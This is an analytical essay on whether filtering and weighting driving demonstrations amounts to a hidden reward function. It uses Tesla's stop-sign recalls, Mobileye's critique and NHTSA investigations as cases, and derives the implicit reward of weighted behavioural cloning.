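# Whether curating driving demonstrations puts hand-specified values back into imitation

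## Imitation learning for driving and the hope of not writing values by hand

Imitation learning methods train a model to do what a competent person, such as a driver, surgeon or warehouse worker, was recorded doing. The idea is old in driving research. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists ALVINN, a simple neural network that followed lanes, among the earliest studies. Carmakers now train far larger networks on recorded driving, partly because driving involves many small trade-offs that nobody has managed to write down.

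A car comes up behind a bicycle on a two-lane road. The driver can wait, cross the centre line to pass with plenty of room, or squeeze past inside the lane.

A *policy* is the function that maps what the car senses to what it does. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the policy takes in the sensor signal, the car's speed and a navigation command, and returns brake and throttle values between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$.

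A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of human driving, with what the car sensed and what the driver did. Researchers usually cut it into pairs of situation and action. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, uses twenty pairs per second, each matching the last quarter second of sensor data to the throttle, brake and steering at that moment. Ten seconds behind a cyclist would give 200 pairs.

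*Behavioural cloning* trains the policy by supervised learning: for each recorded situation, the network predicts the human's action, and training corrects it when the prediction is poor. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over $N$ recorded pairs. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, use this loss for discrete actions. If the policy gave probability 0.5 to what the human did, that pair contributes 0.69 to the sum. At probability 0.05 it contributes 3.0.

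Suppose that 60% of the recorded drivers waited behind the cyclist, 30% swung wide and 10% squeezed past. These shares are the *human base distribution*, and the policy with the lowest possible loss reproduces them, so it squeezes past one cyclist in ten. A policy that waited 98% of the time and took each of the other actions 1% of the time would probably be safer, but its average loss would be 1.85, compared with 0.90 for the policy that matches the drivers. The loss favors common driving, whether or not it is good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) assumes that the expert acts optimally, which would make this harmless.

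For continuous actions, Han and colleagues use the squared difference between the predicted and the human action. The policy that minimises this error outputs the average of what people did, which can be worse than what any of them did. Suppose the waiting drivers hold their line at 20 km/h, the wide passers move 2 metres sideways and the squeezers half a metre, both at 45 km/h. The average is a car that moves 0.65 metres sideways at 30 km/h, which is a close pass of the kind that nine drivers in ten avoided. A network that outputs a whole distribution over actions avoids this problem.

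A *reward function* is a formula that scores behaviour. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write the goal of reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) as the largest possible expected total

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy acts, the formula scores the result, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high totals. This needs no recorded human at all, but somebody has to write $r$. For the cyclist an engineer might take off 1 point for each second of delay, 10 points for each metre short of a 1.5-metre gap, and 15 points for crossing the centre line. Waiting 12 seconds then costs 12 points, a wide pass costs 15, and squeezing past with a gap of half a metre costs 10.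 The car squeezes past. At 20 points per missing metre it waits.

Reinforcement learning does not have to start from a hand-set list of rewards and penalties like that one. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses a reward that mostly measures how far the car strays, in position and speed, from the expert's trajectory, and contrasts this with rule-based rewards that encode driving heuristics. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of imitation learning, works backwards from demonstrations to a reward that would explain them. So for the argument about values, the choice of training algorithm matters less than whether the preferences come from recorded drivers or from engineers.

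### Tesla's planner and the network that replaced it

Tesla has built driving software both ways, and the same engineer has explained both in public. In August 2021 Ashok Elluswamy led the company's planning team, and he described its planner at Tesla's AI Day; CEO Interviews publishes a transcript. Neural networks turned camera video into a three-dimensional description of the scene, and a separate program planned the next 10 to 15 seconds. In his example the car needed two lane changes in a row before a left turn. The program simulated thousands of manoeuvres. One changed lanes early and braked harshly, another sped ahead of the other cars first and risked missing the turn. It chose a candidate on safety, comfort and ease of making the turn, and then adjusted the path to reduce a total cost. Among the terms of that cost were distance from obstacles, travel time and comfort. (A cost is a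 reward with the sign reversed.)

Elluswamy also complained about hand design in 2021, but in the search for a path. In a toy parking problem, a search that used only straight-line distance to the parking space examined 400,000 points. Adding a hint to follow the navigation route reduced this to 22,000, and using a neural network to guide the search reduced it to 288. The network replaced the engineers' hints about where to look. Engineers could still define a good path explicitly, although he added that drivers' interventions could also inform the cost function.

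In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, an October 2025 talk at an ICCV workshop on distilling foundation models for autonomous driving, Elluswamy (2025) extended his complaint to the cost functions themselves. He described a single network that takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next steering and acceleration. He said Tesla had previously worked on explicit systems because engineers could debug them more easily, but had found that "codifying human values is really difficult".

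His first example was braking for an obstacle. A car can keep its speed and brake late, or brake early and gently. Braking too early is slow and braking too late is uncomfortable, and the right point depends on the car's speed and the situation. He saw no single objective value for when to brake and how hard, only human preference.

In the second example, a Tesla on a two-way road meets a large puddle that it can avoid only by moving into the oncoming lane. A hand-written cost function would normally penalize entering that lane heavily, and the engineer would have to weigh the unpleasantness of the puddle against the risk of a head-on collision. A person can see that the road is clear for a long way and goes around. In the February 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy explained why patching the rules does not help much. If one rule forbids the oncoming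 lane and another says to avoid puddles, the two conflict. A third rule that allows the lane when it is empty fails wherever the car cannot see far enough to know that it is empty.

He also likes to show clips of chickens and geese. In one, the car waits for the last chicken to cross, and in another it reverses and drives around geese that are standing still. The difficulty in these cases is more in describing the scene to a planner than in deciding what to value, since most people would wait for a crossing chicken but no engineer wants to write a category for a bird that intends to cross. The braking and puddle examples bear more directly on values.

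After the workshop, Elluswamy drew the general conclusion in a post on X, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He wrote that cars face "mini-trolley problems" all the time and that a robot trained on human data picks up "values that are aligned with what humans value". He repeated the argument in a June 2026 talk with the same title as the February one, adding that comfort depends on the person as well as the situation.

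The puddle is a strong case for this argument, because the right penalty for entering the oncoming lane depends on visibility, speed, the depth of the water and probably several things the engineer has not thought of. But his claim that nobody can write such preferences in code, "at least not very well", is about quality, and the talk includes no measurements of a hand-written planner on the same scenes. His own 2021 presentation slightly weakens the argument. He showed that the old planner's sideways acceleration had roughly the same shape as a human driver's, so a hand-written comfort cost evidently captured something. It is hard to tell from video clips how much the network gained by learning preferences from people and how much by seeing the whole scene at once.

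### The recordings need choosing

Going from "trained on human data" to "aligned with what humans value" also requires that the recorded humans drive the way people would want. Elluswamy does not think they all do. In the June talk he called the long tail of human drivers dangerous, describing people who do horrible things "for no good reason, maybe for fun". A faithful clone would copy this behavior as often as it appears in the data.

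Tesla does not train on everything its fleet records. The fleet produces about 500 years of driving a day, by Elluswamy's account, which is more than the company could store. In the 2025 talk he named several ways of cutting this down: explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for specific scenarios, and a running comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. The February talk gives a school bus and a crossing fire engine as examples of things worth collecting, and mentions that "a lot of work" goes into deciding what is interesting. According to the translation of his post in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), the pipeline picks out interesting, diverse and high-quality samples. "Interesting" and "diverse" seem to describe situations, but "high-quality" could mean either a clean recording or good driving, and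 Elluswamy did not explain which.

Tesla's training also goes beyond cloning. Behavioural cloning measures its errors in situations the expert reached, and *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* warns that a low error there does not by itself establish that a policy can drive. A clone that drifts slightly towards the cyclist soon reaches a position that no careful driver recorded, so it has nothing to copy. Elluswamy has likewise said that good results on recorded data can fail to carry over to the road. Tesla's answer includes a neural network that simulates the cameras' view, so that the policy can drive in simulation and face the results of its own actions. An audience member asked in February whether Tesla gives rewards or penalties in that simulator, for collisions for example. Elluswamy said that it does, and that explicit collision checks can supply them. At least one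 value in the system may well be an ordinary line of code, then. This is a modest concession, because a collision is about the easiest thing in driving to define. His argument was always about subtler preferences, which are supposed to come from the recordings.

### The objection

Critics of the approach, including the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, reply that selecting the data is itself a specification. *Curation* here means every choice about which demonstrations to use, how much each one counts and how to label it. The argument has three premises. (1) Curation changes which actions the policy learns. (2) Adding some reward function would have produced the same change. (3) Engineers chose the curation, and so chose that reward. If all three are true, the values that engineers could not write into a cost function have come back through the data, in a form that is harder to read.

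In the cyclist example, this could happen if an engineer deletes every recording in which the driver left less than a metre of room. That removes the drivers who squeezed past, and a policy cloned from the remaining recordings waits two times in three and swings wide one time in three. The loss formula is unchanged and has no term for clearance, but the policy now keeps its distance because the engineer chose one metre as the cutoff.

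Each premise could still fail. Premise (1) may fail because a trigger that collects school-bus scenes adds situations to the data but need not favour one response to a school bus over another. Premise (2) is a mathematical claim and needs a derivation showing which reward corresponds to which deletion. Premise (3) may be wrong about engineers, since the metre might come from a traffic law, from annotators who marked some passes as bad, or from a small network whose selections nobody inspected one by one.

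The third premise also bears on responsibility. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that it is absurd to place a moral obligation not to kill on an autonomous car, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. Engineers who write a cost function by hand are easy to question because there is a formula to ask about. If choosing recordings is another way of choosing objectives, the people who write the triggers should have to answer the same questions.

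Even if all three premises hold, Elluswamy's puddle example still applies, because deleting bad passes of cyclists is a much smaller job than weighing every puddle against every oncoming lane. The engineer supplied one number, and the recorded drivers supplied the rest of the policy's behavior around bicycles. The open question is whether that is a real advantage over a reward written out in full, and how much of it remains as the curation gets heavier.

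## The stop sign: one behaviour set first in code, then in data

Tesla has twice decided how its cars behave at stop signs, first with a rule in code and later through the recordings it trains on. It answered to the same regulator both times, so the stop sign is a fairly good test of whether values become harder to see and dispute when they are set through data instead of code.

### Seven conditions for rolling through

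In October 2020 Tesla sent new software to a limited group of customers who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system. The software included a function called "rolling stop", which let the car go through some intersections without halting at the stop sign. Tesla explained how it worked fifteen months later, when a recall required it to fill in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US agency that handles vehicle defects.) The car rolled through only if all of these were true:

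1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD settings.
2. The intersection was an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. It had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

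If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Most of these lines reflect a judgement about risk. At an all-way stop the other drivers should be stopping too, and on a 30 mph road a driver who fails to stop is probably not going very fast. The figure of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, so an engineer probably typed 2.5. With firm braking, a car at that speed stops in about a metre. Somebody at Tesla weighed a few seconds of delay against a small risk of collision and decided that, on quiet, slow streets, avoiding the risk did not justify the delay.

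Tesla gave no numbers, though, to define which cars were "relevant", how close "near" was or how much visibility was "sufficient". As The Drive pointed out, the conditions also assume that the car recognises everything around it correctly.

Drivers saw a much shorter version in the settings menu, where anyone who picked the "Average" or "Assertive" driving profile read that the car "may perform rolling stops". Several Twitter users eventually brought this to NHTSA's attention, according to The Drive. Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars.

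Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the function on Twitter, saying there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (quoted in Claims Journal, 2022). Tesla knew of no collisions. But the list shows that the code allowed nearly three times the speed Musk mentioned.

Removing the rolling-stop function was easy. Tesla disabled it in version 2021.44.30.15, which it planned to send to cars over the air from early February 2022. Owners only had to install the update. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* told them that later releases would not contain the function.

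Trouble with stop signs continued after the recall. InsideEVs reported that an FSD tester was ticketed because his car kept rolling at a stop sign in front of a police patrol, though that rests on one driver's word. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles over four kinds of manoeuvre, again including stops at stop signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the concern was how long the car appeared to stand still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was around.

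The second filing gives far less detail than the first. Tesla had listed seven conditions in the first filing's field for the cause, but in the second that field reads "NR", for "not reported". Tesla described the remedy as an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", and noted that it did not concur with the agency's analysis. The difference between the filings comes from what Tesla chose to write down, not from the move to neural networks, because the version of FSD that Tesla would replace later that year still had a largely hand-written planner.

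### The half per cent who stop

FSD 12 replaced the hand-written planner with a network that learned from video. In August 2023 Musk livestreamed a 45-minute test drive of it around Palo Alto. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reported Musk's claim that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Musk also said that the control software in version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had basically none of it.

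At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, according to data Tesla had analysed. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

Musk's remark is a very clear example of the critics' point, because Tesla trained in a value that the recorded drivers mostly did not hold. The preference came from a regulator rather than from Tesla's engineers, who had earlier written a rule with the opposite effect. Most states also require a full stop by law. So premise (3) of the objection, that engineers chose the reward, is true here only in the sense that engineers carried out someone else's choice.

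The meaning of the 0.5% is less clear. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first gives the figure as about 5%, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. A driver who stops fully at nine signs out of ten, with each stop independent of the others, has a $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, chance of stopping fully at fifty signs in a row. The same number could therefore describe drivers who almost never stop fully or drivers who nearly always do. If 0.5% is the share of stops that are full stops, a plain clone would make a full stop about once in 200 approaches, and making that the norm would take a very large weight. If it is the share of drivers who always stop fully, the recordings could contain plenty of full stops, and Tesla would have had much less to correct.

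Musk's word "trained" also doesn't specify the method. Tesla could have deleted the rolling stops, given more weight to the full ones, produced extra full stops on a test track or in simulation, or penalised rolling in its simulator. His other remarks suggest selection. According to Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X*, he explained that Tesla supplies more video when FSD 12 makes a bad decision, that the video should come from good drivers, and that a mixture of ordinary code and AI curates it. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage in which the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff similarly told Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson that Tesla uses human data only from people who "handled a situation well", and that human graders assessed the clips.

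That standard would probably not have produced full stops without some extra rule. A driver who creeps through an empty intersection at 2 mph has arguably driven well, and a passenger might prefer creeping to a complete halt. Somebody at Tesla presumably had to treat stop signs as a special case, which would explain why Musk called the training artificial. US safety officials had not entirely settled the question either. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* mentions, from Isaacson's account, their study of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to creep at stop signs as people do.

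### What the current car does

The evidence on recent versions is thin and conflicting. Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops*, a post by a company that sells car accessories, reports that current FSD stops completely and sometimes twice, once at the sign and again after creeping forward for a better view. But in October 2025 Tesla released a driving profile called "Mad Max" with FSD v14.1.2, and Electrek reported that within 24 hours people had spotted it rolling through stop signs. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) describes social media videos of the same behaviour. NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

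Those clips cannot establish how often the car rolls through stop signs, since people post the striking cases. An outsider can also tell little about why it does so. The new profile may have learned from more assertive drivers, who also roll more. Tesla may have relaxed its selection of full stops for every profile, or the network may never have learned to halt reliably. In 2022 the settings menu explicitly warned drivers about rolling stops, whereas the Mad Max release notes quoted by EVXL describe higher speeds and more frequent lane changes, and owners found out about the rolling stops by driving.

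Some more serious failures may have nothing to do with values. Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. A car may run a stop sign because it failed to detect the sign or because it learned a preference for rolling through, and the two can look much the same to a bystander. Tesla's newest release, v15, addresses detection failures. It began to reach early testers in November 2026, and its release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better detection of road signs.

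The same notes contain an explicit value. FSD can now slow down when it detects a speed camera, but if the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and will not slow there again. The counting looks like ordinary code, so "no line of code" is probably not a full description of the current product. Because the rule is explicit, anyone who thinks drivers should not be able to teach a car to ignore a speed camera can object to it directly.

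### Mobileye's reading

Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye argue in *Autonomous decisions* (2024) that end-to-end training moves "glue code", the programming that connects the parts of a system, into the preparation of the training data. Their example is that rolling stops at stop signs had to be removed from the recordings so that the car would not copy them. They are replying to Tesla's supporters, who say that a single network has no glue code and therefore none of its bugs. They add that bugs may be easier to detect in system code than in data curation, because established methods exist for finding them in code.

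They give no example of such a bug, but one is easy to construct. For example, one team might write a filter that keeps only approaches in which the car's speed reached zero, while another team, working on comfort, writes one that removes recordings with abrupt braking. Drivers who stop completely probably brake harder on average than drivers who roll, so the comfort filter would delete some of the full stops that the first team wanted. Both filters would work as intended, but the car would behave oddly at stop signs, and nobody would find the reason by reading either filter alone.

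The first filter can also cause a fault on its own. Many of the drivers whose speed reached zero stopped because another car was crossing, so a network trained on them sees few full stops at empty intersections, where people roll through and the regulator wanted a change. A hand-written planner can have equally silly faults, but an engineer can step through the program and watch the wrong branch run. With a filter, the engineer has to suspect the data, count the remaining examples, change the rule and train again to see whether that was the cause.

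Mobileye sells a competing design, in which separate subsystems build a description of the road and engineered components help decide what to do. Much of the same essay argues for that design. It estimates that Tesla's FSD went about 10 hours between critical interventions, compared with a target of $10^7$ hours in Mobileye's work with carmakers. Mobileye has an obvious interest in making Tesla's approach look opaque, and the essay doesn't count the bugs found or missed in either kind of system.

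Their own company, Mobileye, has the same sort of glue code. It generates the training labels for its perception networks with an automatic pipeline, and a fault in that pipeline would also reach the car through the data. And 300,000 lines of C++ are visible only in principle. Only a narrower claim seems right to me, that a fault in curation is one training run further from the behaviour than a fault in a planner. How much this matters depends on who is looking, and the regulator saw less of Tesla's code than the argument assumes.

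### What a regulator could read, measure and change

The public record of the 2022 recall contains Tesla's summary of its code but none of the source code. Tesla wrote that summary after NHTSA had started asking questions, more than a year after the function had reached customers. Tesla could summarise a data rule just as briefly, for example "we removed every approach to a stop sign in which the car's speed did not reach zero". That sentence would reveal the value as well as the seven conditions did.

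But the two summaries would support different conclusions. The seven conditions determine what the car will do, as long as its perception is correct. The sentence about the filter describes what Tesla asked for, which the network may or may not have learned. In the 2023 demonstration, the car rolled through a stop sign even though, by Musk's account, Tesla had already trained it to obey them.

A tester can measure the behaviour the same way in both cases, using only the car's speed at the line. With the coded version, the tester can also use the list of conditions to decide where to look. Apart from the speed threshold, which describes the roll itself, six conditions can each be true or false. That makes 64 combinations, and the coded car rolled in only one. If a car makes 300 approaches in one combination without rolling, the tester can be about 95% confident that it rolls less than 1% of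 the time there. Testing all 64 this way would take 19,200 approaches, and Tesla can change the software before anyone has finished. A tester who has the list needs only 300 approaches, all in the combination where the coded car rolled, to check that Tesla has removed the function.

For stop signs this advantage is modest, because the car rolled through them under the ordinary conditions of a quiet neighbourhood, and drivers discovered those conditions without a list. It would be much larger for a value that shows up only in rare circumstances.

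The coded version was also easier to change on demand. Tesla decided to switch the function off ten days after its first meeting with NHTSA, and a software engineer could confirm that it no longer ran. A trained habit can't be switched off this way, so Tesla would have to alter the data and train again, or put an explicit rule on top of the network.

A dispute over speeding in Europe raises the same difficulty. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'* reported in June 2026 that the Swedish Transport Administration had recommended that the EU vote against approving FSD until Tesla disables its ability to speed. Tesla's speed profiles affect how far the car exceeds the limit, so a hard cap may be simple to add. If the network also learned to speed from its recordings, a cap would stop the speeding without removing the learned tendency, though this would presumably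 satisfy the Swedish officials.

### Ways to make the data readable

Carmakers could narrow the gap by documenting their datasets as carefully as they document parts. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm propose a way to do this under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. They treat data as being as safety-critical as code. Their framework links each safety requirement to measurable properties of the dataset, and then to evidence that the dataset has them. For the stop sign, a requirement that the car halt fully could lead to a minimum number of recorded full stops at empty intersections, which an auditor could check. This would catch both filter faults imagined earlier.

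Abbaspour and colleagues mainly work through examples from perception, however, where a label is either right or wrong because the object either is a stop sign or is not. Whether a driver behaved well at that sign is a different sort of label, and a dataset could pass every check on completeness and accuracy and still teach the car to roll through without stopping. They also concede that the field has few concrete demonstrations of tracing a requirement all the way from a safety goal to the data.

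Publishing the selection rules would address values more directly. A maker could release the criteria for each filter and the share of each behaviour before and after it is applied. For stop signs, those two shares would clarify what Elluswamy's 0.5% meant. This works less well when the filter is a neural network or a grader's overall impression, because the maker may have no criterion to publish, only examples of what the filter kept and dropped.

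One could also try to trace a particular action, such as rolling through a stop sign, back to the demonstrations that made it likely. The direct test is to train again without those demonstrations and see whether the car still rolls through, but this takes a lot of computation for a large network. Researchers also have approximate methods that don't require retraining. Both approaches need access to the recordings, so in practice only the maker, or a regulator with the power to demand the data, can use them.

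### What investigators ask for

US investigators have so far made little use of that power, at least in the requests they have published. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In the two most common scenarios, cars drove into intersections against a red light or moved into opposing lanes.

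In December, NHTSA followed up with *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter containing eleven requests. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes what the car perceived and planned to do. It also asked for all relevant tests and modifications, and for the system's theory of operation. None of the requests mentions training data.

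A lawyer could argue that the letter covers it. The definition of the system includes "data", and the ninth request asks for all changes to design, software, material composition, manufacture or supply that relate to the violations. A new filter on red-light recordings should count as such a change. But the wording comes from regulating parts such as brake pads and wiring, and it leaves Tesla considerable room to describe a dataset change as a "software update" that improves performance.

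Several incidents in the same investigation had happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. The opening document does not describe the action. Tesla may have corrected a map, added recordings from that intersection or written a special rule for it, and only some of these would make the car safer at other intersections.

Much of what Tesla does hand over stays out of public view. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers information about 22 reported incidents. A separate NHTSA investigation concerns how FSD copes with glare, fog and dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in that investigation's file were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's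 driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch approval file is sealed too.

The answers can also come slowly. Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA extended the deadline for Tesla's response from 19 January 2026 to 23 February. Tesla expected to process 10 incidents a week, according to a schedule among the agency's papers (NHTSA, 2026). The letter refers to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. If none of these overlapped and Tesla knew of no other incidents, this would take eight weeks at that pace.

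### Testing the car on the road

This secrecy would matter less if regulators could just test the car. NHTSA did not need Tesla's source code in 2023, when it found the problems behind the second recall in its own tests, according to an agency statement quoted by Michigan Public (2023). The current investigation likewise started from complaints, crash reports and press coverage. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reported on a study in which FSD exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs, which could be observed without knowing how Tesla had trained it.

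This is a good reply, and for the stop sign I think it is nearly a complete one.

The law requires a car to reach a speed of zero before the line. A tester can check whether the car did so from a recording of its speed, regardless of what the drivers in Tesla's recordings did.

Tests and complaints tend to reveal rare faults late, though. When NHTSA opened its 2025 investigation, it already had six reports of FSD cars that ran a red light and crashed, and four of those crashes injured people.

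Road tests are also less useful for checking the preferences Elluswamy cares most about. When a car brakes early for an obstacle, or crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, a tester can measure the braking and the clearance, but no statute sets a standard for either. To object, a regulator would need to know which drivers Tesla chose to copy and why, and Tesla has described that choice only in phrases like "handled a situation well".

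## How filters and weights act as a reward function

A regulator who learned which recordings Tesla had kept would still have to work out what preference that selection implies. For simple kinds of curation, the preference can be derived exactly, as the reward function that would have changed the policy in the same way. This is the derivation that premise (2) of the critics' argument requires.

### From a weight to a policy

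Write $\mu(a \mid s)$ for the human base distribution. Engineers attach a weight $w(s,a)$, zero or larger, to each recorded pair, and a pair with weight 2 counts as if it had occurred twice. The cloning loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(s_i,a_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) uses this formula for both weights and filters. A filter is the case where every weight is 0 or 1.

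With unlimited recordings, the contribution of one situation $s$ to the loss is proportional to

$$-\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The products $\mu w$ do not generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)}{Z(s)}.$$

The loss at $s$ is $Z(s)$ times the ordinary cloning loss on data with the shares $\pi^*$, which are the human shares multiplied by the weight and rescaled. The policy with the lowest cloning loss reproduces the shares in its data, so weighted cloning produces $\pi^*$.

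Suppose an engineer gives the cyclist recordings a weight of 1 for waiting, 2 for a wide pass and 0.1 for a squeeze. Multiplying these weights by the drivers' shares of 60%, 30% and 10% gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, which add up to 1.21. Dividing each product by that total shows that the policy waits 49.6% of the time, passes wide equally often and squeezes past 0.8% of the time.

### The same policy as the answer to a reward problem

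The other half of the identity needs a measure of how far a policy is from human driving. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own actions, of the logarithm of how many times more often the policy takes each action than drivers do. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always waits behind the cyclist is 0.51 nats from the drivers, and one that always squeezes past is 2.3 nats from them. The divergence is infinite if the policy sometimes takes an action that no driver ever took.

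Now score a policy by its expected $\log w$ minus its KL divergence from the drivers:

$$\sum_a \pi \log w \;-\; \sum_a \pi \log\frac{\pi}{\mu} \;=\; \sum_a \pi \log\frac{\mu w}{\pi} \;=\; \log Z(s) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The last step replaces $\mu w$ with $Z\pi^*$. Since $Z(s)$ does not depend on the policy and a KL divergence is never negative, the score is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the weighted clone also maximises the reward $\log w$ minus a penalty for departing from human driving. We can therefore call $\log w$ the *implicit reward*, the reward function that would have produced the same policy as the weights. The table shows the calculation for the cyclist.

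| Policy | Expected $\log w$ | KL divergence from drivers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Weighted clone | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Always swings wide | 0.69 | 1.20 | −0.51 |

If the reward were the whole objective, always swinging wide would win. The penalty holds the car back because most drivers wait.

A filter sets $\log w$ to 0 for every pair it keeps and to minus infinity for every pair it removes. Deleting the demonstrations of squeezing past therefore adds an infinite penalty for squeezing past but no reward for either waiting or swinging wide. So the critics are right that a filter acts as a reward, but the car's preference for waiting over swinging wide still comes from the drivers.

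Labels can work in the same way. Suppose engineers keep every recording, mark some as "good", show the network the mark during training and always supply the mark "good" on the road. By Bayes' rule the car then drives according to

$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{good}) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)\,P(\text{good} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{good} \mid s)},$$

which is the weighted clone with $w = P(\text{good} \mid s,a)$. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues describes a version in which the mark is a number, the total reward of the recording. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that such policies can become much worse when the user requests a higher total than any in the data.

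### What a full stop costs

Suppose that Elluswamy's 0.5% was the share of stops that are full stops, so that 1 driver in 200 halts completely. The odds of a full stop are 1 to 199. A weight $w$ on full stops multiplies these odds by $w$. For the car to stop fully 95% of the time the odds must be 19 to 1, so

$$w = 19 \times 199 = 3{,}781, \qquad \log w \approx 8.2 \text{ nats}.$$

Most of this reward offsets the drivers' habit of rolling instead of stopping. A weight of 199, or 5.3 nats, only gets the car to an even split between the two, and the remaining 2.9 nats raise the stopping rate to 95%. Reaching 99% takes a weight of 19,701, and each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) takes another 2.3 nats.

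If drivers stop fully at nine signs out of ten, which the 0.5% figure also allows, a weight of 2.1 is enough, and the implicit reward is 0.75 nats. Two carmakers could therefore sell cars that behave identically at stop signs but have implicit rewards that differ by a factor of eleven. So the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much an engineer cares about something. To predict the car's behaviour, an auditor needs to know both the weight and what the drivers did. With both, the prediction is a simple calculation, at least under the ideal conditions of the proof.

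### Weights on whole trips

Companies may well judge a clip or a whole trip and not each action in it. If a trip $\tau$ gets the weight $W(\tau)$, then every pair in it counts $W(\tau)$ times, and the weight on an action becomes an average over the recorded trips that contain it:

$$w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,W(\tau) \mid s,a\,\right].$$

Because the situation $s$ is the same for all the actions being compared, the averages differ mainly through what followed each action. (They can also differ through the driver, if the people who roll through stop signs also tailgate and a filter removes tailgaters.)

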